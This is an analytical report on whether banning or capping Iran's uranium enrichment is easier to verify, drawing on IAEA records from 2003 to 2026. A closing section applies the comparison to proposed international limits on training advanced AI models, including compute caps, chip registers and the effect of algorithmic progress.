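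Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including three units at Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, confirms that 13 of them, including those at Bushehr, escaped damage in June 2025. But inspectors had seen only Bushehr since the February attack. The EU complained in September that the agency had been unable to carry out any inspections during the latest reporting period. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but, Murphy reported in November, went nowhere else.

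Iran blames the attacks, and in February it told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said in November that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The four Western powers answered that Grossi had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran understandably fears that an exact account of its uranium and machines would help the United States and Israel choose targets. But that fear does not release it from its safeguards agreement, which the IAEA says no state may suspend, or explain why inspectors could not visit undamaged laboratories in Tehran.

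The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, about nine tonnes of it as gas. Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60% and estimated only the other 8. They now cannot say how much uranium Iran has or where it is. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium, and Iran refused a request to visit. Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched material was still there.

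Those tunnels may also contain the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. In 2021 Iran had stopped giving early notice of new plants, so the agency learned of this one late. The agency has since offered to examine the design in an office in Tehran if a visit was impossible. In November 2026 it reported that Iran had still not shown it the plans, and said it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters. Iran says the plant came under military attack but has not said whether it held nuclear material. Ruhe says it does not appear to have been hit. The IAEA cannot check because it doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

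If both the plant and the uranium are in the tunnels, Iran may have its most dangerous material near a place where it could enrich that material further. No public evidence shows that the plant contains working centrifuges, but a government trying to confirm that Iran is not enriching would want to look there first.

Iran's current halt is thus a test of how easy zero is to verify. Governments that accept snapback hold that Iran must suspend all enrichment, which is the simplest possible rule, and Iranian officials have said that enrichment stopped because of the damage. But the IAEA reported in June that it could not verify this. It would be equally unable to verify a 3.67% cap. In November it added that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The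 agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. The agency still wants Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors return without further delay, but it has suggested that Iran could begin with "incremental steps".

### A new baseline

Inspectors can measure change only from a known starting point, or baseline. They would have to reconstruct one before they could verify any agreement, and it would have to cover more than the uranium enriched to 60% that has dominated the negotiations.

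Iran would have to show inspectors every store of enriched uranium so that they could weigh it, sample it and compare the total with the estimate for 13 June 2025. Bomb damage makes this harder because gas may have leaked from broken cylinders and some containers may be under rubble. Goldston estimates that the 60% stock is enough for nine bombs, so if about 11% of it remained unaccounted for, that would be enough for one. Inspectors would have to decide whether Iran had lost the missing material in the bombing or hidden it.

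The centrifuge count would be less certain, since inspectors never had a figure for how many Iran made after February 2021. They would need production records, purchases of materials, interviews with engineers, and access to the wreckage at Natanz and Fordow. A small error could matter a great deal, because by Goldston's figures a single hidden cascade of 175 IR-6 machines could enrich one-ninth of the 60% stock to weapons grade in less than a month. If Iran had no highly enriched uranium left, the same cascade would need more than five years to make enough for an implosion bomb. Accounting for the uranium first would make errors in the centrifuge count much less dangerous.

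Inspectors would also have to trace the ore concentrate Iran has produced since 2021, because a few missing tonnes could feed a secret plant. They would need to visit the Isfahan plant and Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz they have never entered. Ruhe cites reports that Iran moved centrifuges to Pickaxe after the 2025 strikes, and asks where those machines could have come from if the bombing had destroyed or buried the known ones.

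The two camps largely agree on this list. The Arms Control Association, which favours a cap, asked for much of it even before the 2025 war, and Ruhe would add a full disclosure of past weapons work. They disagree mainly about timing. The association would write the baseline into the agreement, with deadlines, while Ruhe would make it a precondition for negotiations. He admits Iran is very unlikely to agree.

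Ruhe is right that Washington would be taking a risk if it lifted sanctions before it knew what Iran had. But under his order of events, Iran would have to reveal where its most valuable assets are, during a conflict, in return for only a meeting. An agreement could reduce Washington's risk by holding back most of the sanctions relief until the IAEA had completed the baseline. Grossi, who attended the Geneva talks as an adviser, has warned that a deal without detailed inspections would be "an illusion of an agreement".

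### What depends on the limit and what depends on access

At known sites, at least, a ban on enrichment is somewhat easier to verify than a cap. Under a ban, inspectors would not have to judge whether a replacement centrifuge was justified, whether a purity reading was an accident or whether fuel counted towards a stockpile. A cap requires those judgements every month, but it also keeps inspectors inside the plants and in regular contact with the people who run them.

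The larger uncertainties are about access. Under either policy, inspectors cannot account for the existing uranium, count the centrifuges made since 2021 or look inside the Isfahan tunnels unless Iran lets them. They would need the same rights at mines, workshops and undeclared sites whether Iran were allowed to run no centrifuges or a thousand. A tightly inspected cap would therefore be easier to verify than a ban with only ordinary safeguards.

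Inspectors' access also has to last as long as the limit does. Under the JCPOA, inspectors would have monitored rotor production for five years after the purity limit expired, and ore concentrate for ten. A permanent ban would need similar monitoring permanently. Ratifying the Additional Protocol would provide only part of that monitoring, because the protocol does not give the IAEA continuous surveillance of the equipment that makes rotors.

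In the summer of 2026, the two governments disagreed as much about inspectors' access as they did about enrichment. Vance said a final deal would give inspectors "the permanent ability to inspect any suspicious sites in Iran". Iranian officials said the talks had not changed their refusal to let inspectors into the bombed plants.

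## What each demand has obtained

Inspectors no longer know how large Iran's programme is, but for most of the dispute they counted its centrifuges and weighed its uranium every few months. Their figures show what Iran was doing while each demand was in force. The table below gives stocks in kilograms of uranium. Until 2015 the IAEA usually reported the weight of the uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about 50% more than the weight of the uranium in it. For example, the 196 kilograms of gas enriched to 20% that Iran held in November 2013 contained 133.1 kilograms of uranium, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

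| Date | Demand in force | Iran's programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2004 | Suspension, partly observed | No enrichment; 1,274 assembled centrifuge rotors |
| April 2006 | Suspension, refused | One cascade of 164 machines, enriching to 3.6%; two more under construction |
| November 2013 | Suspension, under Security Council resolutions | 19,466 centrifuges installed, about 10,000 running; about 4,800 kg at 3.5% and 133 kg at 20% |
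| 2014–2015 | Freeze during talks | No additional centrifuges; no enrichment above 5% |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | The JCPOA's cap | 5,060 centrifuges enriching; at most about 200 kg at 3.67% |
| August 2021 | Return to the cap | 2,441 kg in all; enrichment to 60% under way |
| August 2024 | Return to the cap, with no active talks | Just under 165 kg at up to 60% |
| 13 June 2025 | Zero, from the United States | More than 20,000 centrifuges; 9,875 kg in all, 440.9 kg of it at up to 60% |
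| November 2026 | Zero, from the United States | Known plants destroyed or badly damaged; no confirmed enrichment; stock unverified |

Iran added centrifuges for more than seven years while the Security Council told it to stop, and then kept to limits it had agreed to. These figures appear to favour a cap, but other things besides the demand also changed from one row to the next.

### Growth under a demand to stop

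Iran resumed enrichment in February 2006 with a single centrifuge. It then moved on to cascades of 10 and 20 machines and completed one of 164 in March, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013) lists 15,748 IR-1s and 1,008 of the more advanced IR-2ms at Natanz, and 2,710 centrifuges at Fordow, seven and a half years later. The total was almost 120 times the number of machines in the March 2006 cascade.

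The demand for suspension did not necessarily cause this growth, because Iran had planned an even larger programme before anyone asked it to stop. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that Iran had designed its two plants at Natanz for 1,000 and 50,000 centrifuges. By 2013 Iran had installed less than two-fifths of that total, and only about half of those machines were running. Sanctions made specialised materials hard to buy, and IR-1s often broke. Around the start of 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked an estimated 1,000 of them. Nobody can say how much each of these problems slowed Iran, but the demand alone did not stop the programme.

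Even the harshest sanctions do not seem to have slowed Iran's installation of centrifuges. In 2012 the United States and the European Union cut off much of Iran's oil income. In one quarter that autumn Iran installed 644 centrifuges at Fordow and nearly 1,000 at Natanz, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*. It added more than 1,800 at Natanz between May and August 2013, but only four over the following three months.

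That sudden stop came before the interim deal of 24 November, so the deal cannot explain it. Dahl (2013), in *Iran Putting Brakes on Nuclear Expansion Under Rouhani*, linked it to President Rouhani, who had taken office in August, and Davenport and colleagues saw a political decision to pause. But Rouhani had won the election partly by promising to end the sanctions, and in March Burns had told the Iranians that Washington might accept limited enrichment. The election, the sanctions and the American concession all came within about a year and a half, so the figures are not enough to separate their effects.

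### How much the first suspension stopped

Supporters of zero enrichment have a better case in the years before 2006. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003, six months after American troops reached Baghdad, and US intelligence later concluded that Iran had ended its organised weapons programme that year. They argue that Iran stopped because it feared an invasion and started again when the danger had passed.

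The suspension kept uranium out of Iran's centrifuges for about 27 months, but for much of that time it did not stop Iran from building more of them. The IAEA (2004) reported that three private companies kept making parts in spring 2004 because of contract disputes. Iran openly resumed assembling centrifuges that summer, and by October it had 1,274 finished rotors, enough for seven cascades of 164 machines. It would not let inspectors seal the new rotors, and the agency said it could not consider its monitoring effective without seals.

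The Paris Agreement closed most of these gaps. In a board resolution, the IAEA (2004) noted "with concern" that Iran had produced UF6 up to 22 November, the day the wider suspension took effect. Iran then asked to use 20 sets of centrifuge components for research, but dropped the request within days. On 29 November, ElBaradei (2004) said in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had put cameras on the components and could now verify the whole suspension. The wider suspension lasted a little over eight months, until Iran restarted the Isfahan conversion plant.

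Fear of invasion may have played a part, but Iran also had a more immediate reason to stop. Kerr reported that the November suspension led the IAEA's board not to refer Iran to the Security Council, although Washington wanted a referral. By January 2006, when Iran announced that it would resume enrichment research, American forces were fighting an insurgency in Iraq, the E3 had made an offer that Iran considered an insult, and Ahmadinejad was president. Iran had announced the Isfahan restart before he took office, so he did not begin the reversal, but he may have made it harder to undo. The end of the suspension is therefore poor evidence for any single explanation.

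### What the cap held and what it left

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) divides the JCPOA's history at 8 May 2019. From 16 January 2016, when inspectors began verifying Iran's commitments, until that date, the agency reported the two small excesses of heavy water but no breach of the limits on enrichment level, enriched uranium stockpile or number of enriching centrifuges. Iran then abandoned its commitments step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* (2015) reported that Iran was already taking out machines at Natanz and Fordow two months before the sanctions ended.

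Supporters of a cap say that Iran kept to the limits while other governments gave it economic relief in return. Their case is slightly stronger than that, because Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before exceeding the limits, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade.

The change in 2019 is the least confounded comparison in the table. Rouhani was president before and after it, inspectors had the same access, and the programme had been steady for more than three years. The main change was in American policy. This is good evidence that the American withdrawal led the programme to grow, though not that Iran would have kept it small once the limits expired. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of demanding zero enrichment, because Trump left the deal, restored sanctions and made the new demand within a few months.

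Critics reply that the cap preserved the base for Iran's later advances. The number of installed centrifuges was much the same in June 2025 as in November 2013, but the machines were far better. By Holdren's figures, the IR-1s running in 2013 delivered perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 SWU a year, compared with 60,000 to 100,000 for the plants of 2025. Iran was only testing the IR-4 and IR-6 in 2013 but had both in full-sized cascades by 2025. The critics are partly right, because the JCPOA let Iran continue limited research on these models and keep its older machines in storage. A ban that left Iran with its workshops and engineers would have had the same weakness.

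The years from 2021 to 2025 are awkward for both camps. The Biden administration was asking for a cap, not zero, and the programme still grew. The total stock is a misleading measure of that growth. Punja reported in *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* that it fell by almost 800 kilograms between May and August 2021, because Iran was feeding uranium enriched to 2% back into its centrifuges to make a smaller amount at 5%. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from nothing in early 2021 to just under 165 kilograms in August 2024, according to dpa's *Iran nuclear fears*. Iran was adding about 8 kilograms a month at that point, and an average of nearly 28 a month over the next ten months.

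Supporters of zero enrichment blame Biden for not enforcing the sanctions, which let Iran sell more oil to China. They can fairly say that nobody has tested what ten years of steady pressure would do. However, Iran's enrichment program began growing under Trump's sanctions, and Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021, while he was still in office. Supporters of a cap can attribute all of this growth to Trump's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal, but they have to explain why Iran did not accept the nearly finished agreement of March 2022. Iran held out partly because it wanted a guarantee against another withdrawal, but its other demands had little to do with enrichment.

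Sabotage and censure also affected when Iran acted. In February 2006 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol the day after the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Security Council. On 11 April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. On 12 June 2025, the day the board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran told the agency that it would replace the IR-1s in six cascades at Fordow with IR-6s, a plan it had first declared in 2022. Such incidents probably led Iran to expand enrichment sooner than planned more often than they caused the expansion.

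### What refusing a small programme cost in 2005

The E3 rejected Iran's proposal for a monitored plant of about 3,000 centrifuges, but by November 2007 Iran was running nearly that many without any agreed limit. The refusal delayed a plant of that size by two years at most, since Iran would also have needed time to install the machines under its own proposal.

The demand for zero enrichment had already left Iran with more nuclear material. The IAEA reported that the Isfahan plant produced about 110 tonnes of UF6 between September 2005 and April 2006. By Holdren's figures, that contained enough natural uranium for about a dozen bombs, though Iran did not yet have the centrifuges to enrich it. Under Rouhani's last proposal, Iran would have exported the plant's output. By 2013, Iran had more than six times as many centrifuges as it had suggested in 2005, a second enrichment plant inside a mountain,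 and uranium enriched to 20%. The P5+1 then spent two years negotiating a reduction to 5,060 working centrifuges.

All this counts against the refusal only if Iran would have kept to a deal, and its conduct gave the E3 reasons for doubt. It had concealed much of its programme until October 2003. PBS (2004) reported that Iran had then violated the first suspension agreement. According to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran replied that it had promised only a temporary halt and that Europe had defaulted first. More seriously, the IAEA concluded in 2015 that some work relevant to a weapon had continued until 2009. Under a 2005 deal, Iran might therefore have run an inspected plant while continuing secret research elsewhere, and it might still have built Fordow.

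Iran usually broke limits openly at the plants it had declared, though with little warning. It wrote to the IAEA on 23 June 2004 that it would resume making centrifuges on 29 June, and on 3 January 2006 that it would resume enrichment research on 9 January. Together with the record of 2016 to 2019, this suggests that Iran would probably have respected the limits at a monitored plant for as long as it expected permission to expand. The E3 would then have faced a new dispute within a few years, with Ahmadinejad in office, because Iran saw 3,000 centrifuges as a first stage.

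Accepting the offer would have had drawbacks too. Iran's engineers would have gained experience earlier, and Russia and China might have been slower to support sanctions against a plant that Europe had approved. But the engineers gained that experience anyway, and inspectors lost their access under the Additional Protocol for a decade. The E3 would probably have done better to test the offer, even if it had only delayed the larger programme.

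### What the bombing achieved

Years of demands and sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium. Inspectors saw the Fordow plant operating on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz operating the next day. But within two weeks, Israeli and US bombing had destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The strikes also hit the conversion plant at Isfahan, including the area for making uranium metal, and workshops for centrifuge parts in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan.

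Some of these losses set Iran back more than others. More than 90% of its enriched uranium was already gas, so Iran would not need a conversion plant before enriching it further. It would need a production line for uranium metal to make the core of a bomb, and workshops to equip a new enrichment plant. Iran may have saved some equipment, since Araghchi wrote to the IAEA on the first day of the attack that it would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials".

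The effect of the 2026 war on enrichment is much harder to identify. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its programme after the first strikes. Emma Sandifer, an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said in *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026) that there was little evidence of rebuilding beyond repairs at Natanz and Isfahan. Hürriyet Daily News reported further strikes on nuclear sites during the new war. After three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of the programme had not changed much, according to Shafaq News. That may mean the strikes achieved little, but inspectors had not seen enough to judge.

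Official assessments of Iran's intentions have been more consistent than policies towards the country. Davenport cites all of these assessments except the last, which comes from Reuters.

| Date | Body | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | US intelligence | Iran ended its organised weapons programme in 2003 (high confidence) |
| 2015 | IAEA | Some relevant work continued until 2009; no credible evidence of any after that |
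| 2025, before the strikes | US intelligence | Iran was not building a weapon, though pressure on Khamenei to restart the programme had probably grown |
| 2 March 2026 | Grossi, IAEA | No sign of a "structured nuclear weapons program" |
| 18 March 2026 | Gabbard, US intelligence | The 2025 strikes "obliterated" the enrichment programme; no effort to rebuild it since |
| 13 November 2026 | IAEA | The agency's lack of information about the enriched uranium is a "serious proliferation concern" |

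Iran has not built a bomb so far, so every policy since 2003 has succeeded if that was its only aim. No assessment made before June 2025 found that Iran had decided to build one, so the assessments do not show that the strikes prevented a bomb. The strikes did deprive Iran of the plants that could have made weapons-grade uranium within days of a decision to build a bomb. That is a real gain for governments that did not want to rely on judging Khamenei's intentions.

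The bombing reduced outside knowledge of the programme, though it did not cause all of the uncertainty. Iran had removed the IAEA's monitoring cameras and other JCPOA equipment in June 2022, and the agency says it will never be able to reconstruct the full record of centrifuge production. Gabbard's confidence is easier to justify for large, known sites, which satellites can monitor, than for a small underground hall.

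The strikes also failed to make Iran accept zero enrichment. By June 2026 Washington had agreed only to discuss Iranian enrichment, and by November it was demanding zero again. Press TV's *Mission unaccomplished* (2026) was wrong to claim that June that the American demand had collapsed and that Washington had been forced to accept Iranian enrichment as a reality. Iran kept its claim to enrichment but became willing to discuss a long pause, whereas before the first strikes it had insisted that enrichment would continue. Force probably contributed to this change. Iran also had less to lose from a pause once its plants were in ruins, and the United States was by then discussing large economic benefits in return.

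By December Iran's tone had hardened again, and Araghchi said Iran was better prepared for war than it had been for the last one, Xinhua reported. Iran had by then gone almost 18 months without confirmed enrichment, less than the 27 months it suspended enrichment under the deal it accepted in 2003. Its engineers had to learn how to run a cascade of 164 centrifuges when that suspension ended, but they would have nearly two decades of experience if they started again now.

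## What the dispute suggests for capping or prohibiting AI development

People disagree in a similar way about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), with some wanting governments to prohibit the development of the most capable systems and others willing to allow it below a monitored limit. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In the terms of the Iranian dispute, this is an open-ended suspension, because development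 could resume once those conditions were met.

Some developers favour limits that they could raise in stages. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants companies to adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in the one Pachocki had chosen.

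### A prohibition written as a cap

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence built with today's methods would threaten human survival. The United States and China would lead their draft agreement, which would restrict training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers (its weights). The agreement measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

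| Training | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve, using only listed techniques |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |

Within 120 days, governments would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, inspected facilities. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI models. This resembles the American offer of imported fuel to Iran, which would have given the country the civil benefit of nuclear fuel without the means of producing it.

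The draft's ceiling on training computation is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow.

The draft is meant to prohibit superintelligence, but it relies mainly on a cap. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can test for that capability in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they note that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore cap the number of operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate beforehand.

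Zero enrichment doesn't have this problem, because a centrifuge either contains uranium gas or does not. The closest AI equivalent would be banning all training or destroying the chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing existing AI services. Much of the disagreement over whether to prohibit or cap AI is therefore about how low to set the cap and what other limits to add.

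The draft is also vague about when the halt would end. Its possible conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Both the United States and China would have to agree to raise the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. The E3 and Iran also left the end of their 2003 suspension undefined. Jenkins proposed tying the halt to an event, which for AI would have to be more specific than "scientific consensus".

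### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear agreements

AI researchers were studying nuclear agreements before these proposals appeared. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether methods of checking nuclear agreements could also check rules on large-scale AI training. The main review covers formal treaties, and an appendix covers the agreements with Iran. In the review, Baker found that inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, such as Natanz, but that the strongest verification system of each type had no known major failures.

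Baker recommends building a limited inspection system for AI early, with powers that governments could expand quickly. Every strong nuclear inspection system replaced a weaker one, and early practice would make later inspections easier to accept. Methods that check chips without exposing a company's data or software would also help. The Iranian record supports starting early, but inspectors can also lose access, as they did when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006 and again in 2021.

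Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, discuss the JCPOA directly, though only in a few paragraphs. They use it as an example of how the IAEA and the Security Council handle a violation. From this and four other case studies they draw five general lessons:

- Agreements need strong verification.
- Countries with advanced capabilities usually get extra power in the institutions that run an agreement.
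- Inspection has to be balanced against the protection of secrets.
- Rules must adapt as technology changes.
- Sharing the benefits of a technology gives countries a reason to join.

The paper predates the bombing of Iran and snapback. These events suggest adding to its list of lessons that an agreement has to survive a change of government in its most powerful member, which the JCPOA did not.

The Iran deal has not become a standard precedent for AI. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and American–Soviet arms control when explaining the limits they propose on training, chips and research, but they do not cite the Iran deal.

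### Matching the parts

The table matches parts of enrichment with parts of AI development. Scher and colleagues use the term "breakout time" and compare chip monitoring to IAEA safeguards. The other matches, and the judgements of how well they fit, are this report's inferences and do not appear in their paper or the two earlier ones.

| Enrichment | AI development | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Good; inspectors can count both, and both have civil and dangerous uses |
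| Separative work needed for a bomb | Operations needed to train a dangerous model | Poor; nobody knows the second figure, and better methods reduce it |
| Enriched uranium | Weights of trained models | Partial; both store work already done, but anyone holding the weights can copy them |
| Centrifuge research | Research on chips and training methods | Partial; AI research improves the machines and also reduces the work required |
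| Breakout time | Time from breaking an agreement to having a dangerous system | Partial; the end point is unknown |

Stockpiled AI chips are more like Iran's stored centrifuges than its uranium, because a chip can keep performing operations, just as a centrifuge can keep performing separative work. Inspectors can't tell what a chip or a centrifuge is for by examining it alone. They could examine the network between chips, because with the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could therefore limit chips to running models.

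In one respect, AI chips are easier to control than centrifuges. Iran builds its own centrifuges in workshops that inspectors have not monitored since 2021. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could start counting new chips at a few factories, but existing chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily but might struggle to find a cluster of fewer than 100. The gap in the record of Iran's centrifuges suggests that governments should start a chip register well before they agree on any limit.

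Model weights resemble enriched uranium because someone who has them can skip most of the work, so the draft sets a lower limit for further training of existing models than for training new ones. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained above the draft's 10²⁴ ceiling, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. According to the draft, governments cannot stop people from using those models. Inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium that Iran kept under the JCPOA, but deleting a set of weights does not prove that they are gone, because another copy may exist. The stockpile limit, which did the most to close off a covert route in Iran, therefore has only a weak counterpart in AI.

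Permitted machines could also break the cap quickly. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s working at half their maximum speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the prohibited level in under three hours. This extrapolation ignores the losses of running so many chips together, and crossing the line would not in itself produce a dangerous model. Still, a low ceiling on each training run resembles a 3% purity limit on a country that has kept 100,000 SWU of centrifuges. Either limit gives little warning if the equipment to exceed it is already installed.

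Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country breaking the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have much longer to intervene. The draft keeps the chips and relies on inspectors, possible remote shutdown and the threat of enforcement. That approach is closer to capping Iran's enrichment than to dismantling its program.

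### A fixed cap when methods improve

Better centrifuges have already reduced the protection that the JCPOA's limits would offer if Iran returned to them. Research would weaken a fixed limit on AI training much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means that developers can train a model of the same ability with about a sixth as many operations as a year earlier. Iran's best centrifuges took ten years to improve by about the same factor.

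Suppose that governments cap training at 10²⁴ operations but do not restrict research. After one year, a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run six times as large using the original methods. After two years, it would match a run 36 times as large, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. After a little over two and a half years, it would pass the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations without anyone breaking the rule.

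To hold capability steady, governments would have to divide the cap by 36 over those two years, to about 2.8 × 10²² operations. They would also have to find much smaller clusters. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would at first need two years to match a prohibited run, but after two years of progress they would need about 20 days. Scher and colleagues make the same argument with an earlier estimate of threefold progress a year, or ninefold over two years. They conclude that even household computers would eventually become dangerous, and that governments must therefore restrict research as well as training.

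A constant sixfold rate is an assumption, and the true rate under a cap could be lower. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a rate measured at the largest scales would overstate the gains available below a low cap. A cap might also slow research by preventing large experiments.

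Other evidence suggests that past rates could be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Since early 2026 the score has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Some of this acceleration may come from newer models using more computing power rather than from better algorithms, but it is still a reason not to treat the sixfold rate as an upper bound.

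In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI law SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, although it expects this to subject more of its own models to regulation.

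The disclosure matters most for proposals with high caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap on training. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A cap of 10²⁷ would not have stopped any of the Claude models Kaplan described. The disclosure is less informative about the 10²⁴ cap, because a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still exceed that cap many times over.

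People who follow treaty proposals disagree about how much the news matters. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, because unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models might have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov is right that the disclosure covers most but not all models, but backslashN's concern would still apply after a few more years of algorithmic progress.

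Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ operations, with an international body updating the number. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need American and Chinese approval. The JCPOA had no similar way to tighten its limits when centrifuges improved. Quick revision would help an AI agreement stay effective. But each reduction would require countries to give up something they had been allowed to do, and the Iranian talks suggest they would want compensation.

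A different measure, perplexity, might need fewer revisions. Pachocki prefers it because it reflects better methods as well as more computing. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the usual perplexity figures aren't comparable between companies. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more of them per word than OpenAI's. That lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit than they are. Measuring perplexity over a common unit of text could correct for this. Kaplan notes that perplexity also doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making a model much more capable.

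Counting operations raises a similar question, because experts disagree over whether to include later training and the computing a model uses when it runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Thresholds can more realistically serve that purpose than separate safe models from dangerous ones.

### Where the comparison is weakest

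Physics fixes the share of uranium-235 that makes a good bomb, so negotiators could work backwards from it to limits that would give a year's warning. AI has no agreed equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. The prohibited levels in the proposals differ by a factor of 1,000, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they set a low ceiling. This is reasonable if the possible harm is human extinction, but they can't show a sceptical government how dangerous a ceiling ten times higher would be.

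The states making demands of Iran were stronger than Iran and did not offer to stop their own enrichment. Under an AI agreement, by contrast, the United States and China would restrain each other, and each would have to accept inspectors at its own data centres. Neither could bomb the other's facilities without risking nuclear war.

American–Russian arms control is a better guide to that relationship. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries said they would still observe the treaty's limits on warheads, but this became harder to confirm. Rivals may therefore keep to a limit for a time after they lose the means of checking it. Losing those means would be more dangerous with AI, because a secret training run could take weeks, while building a larger nuclear arsenal takes years.

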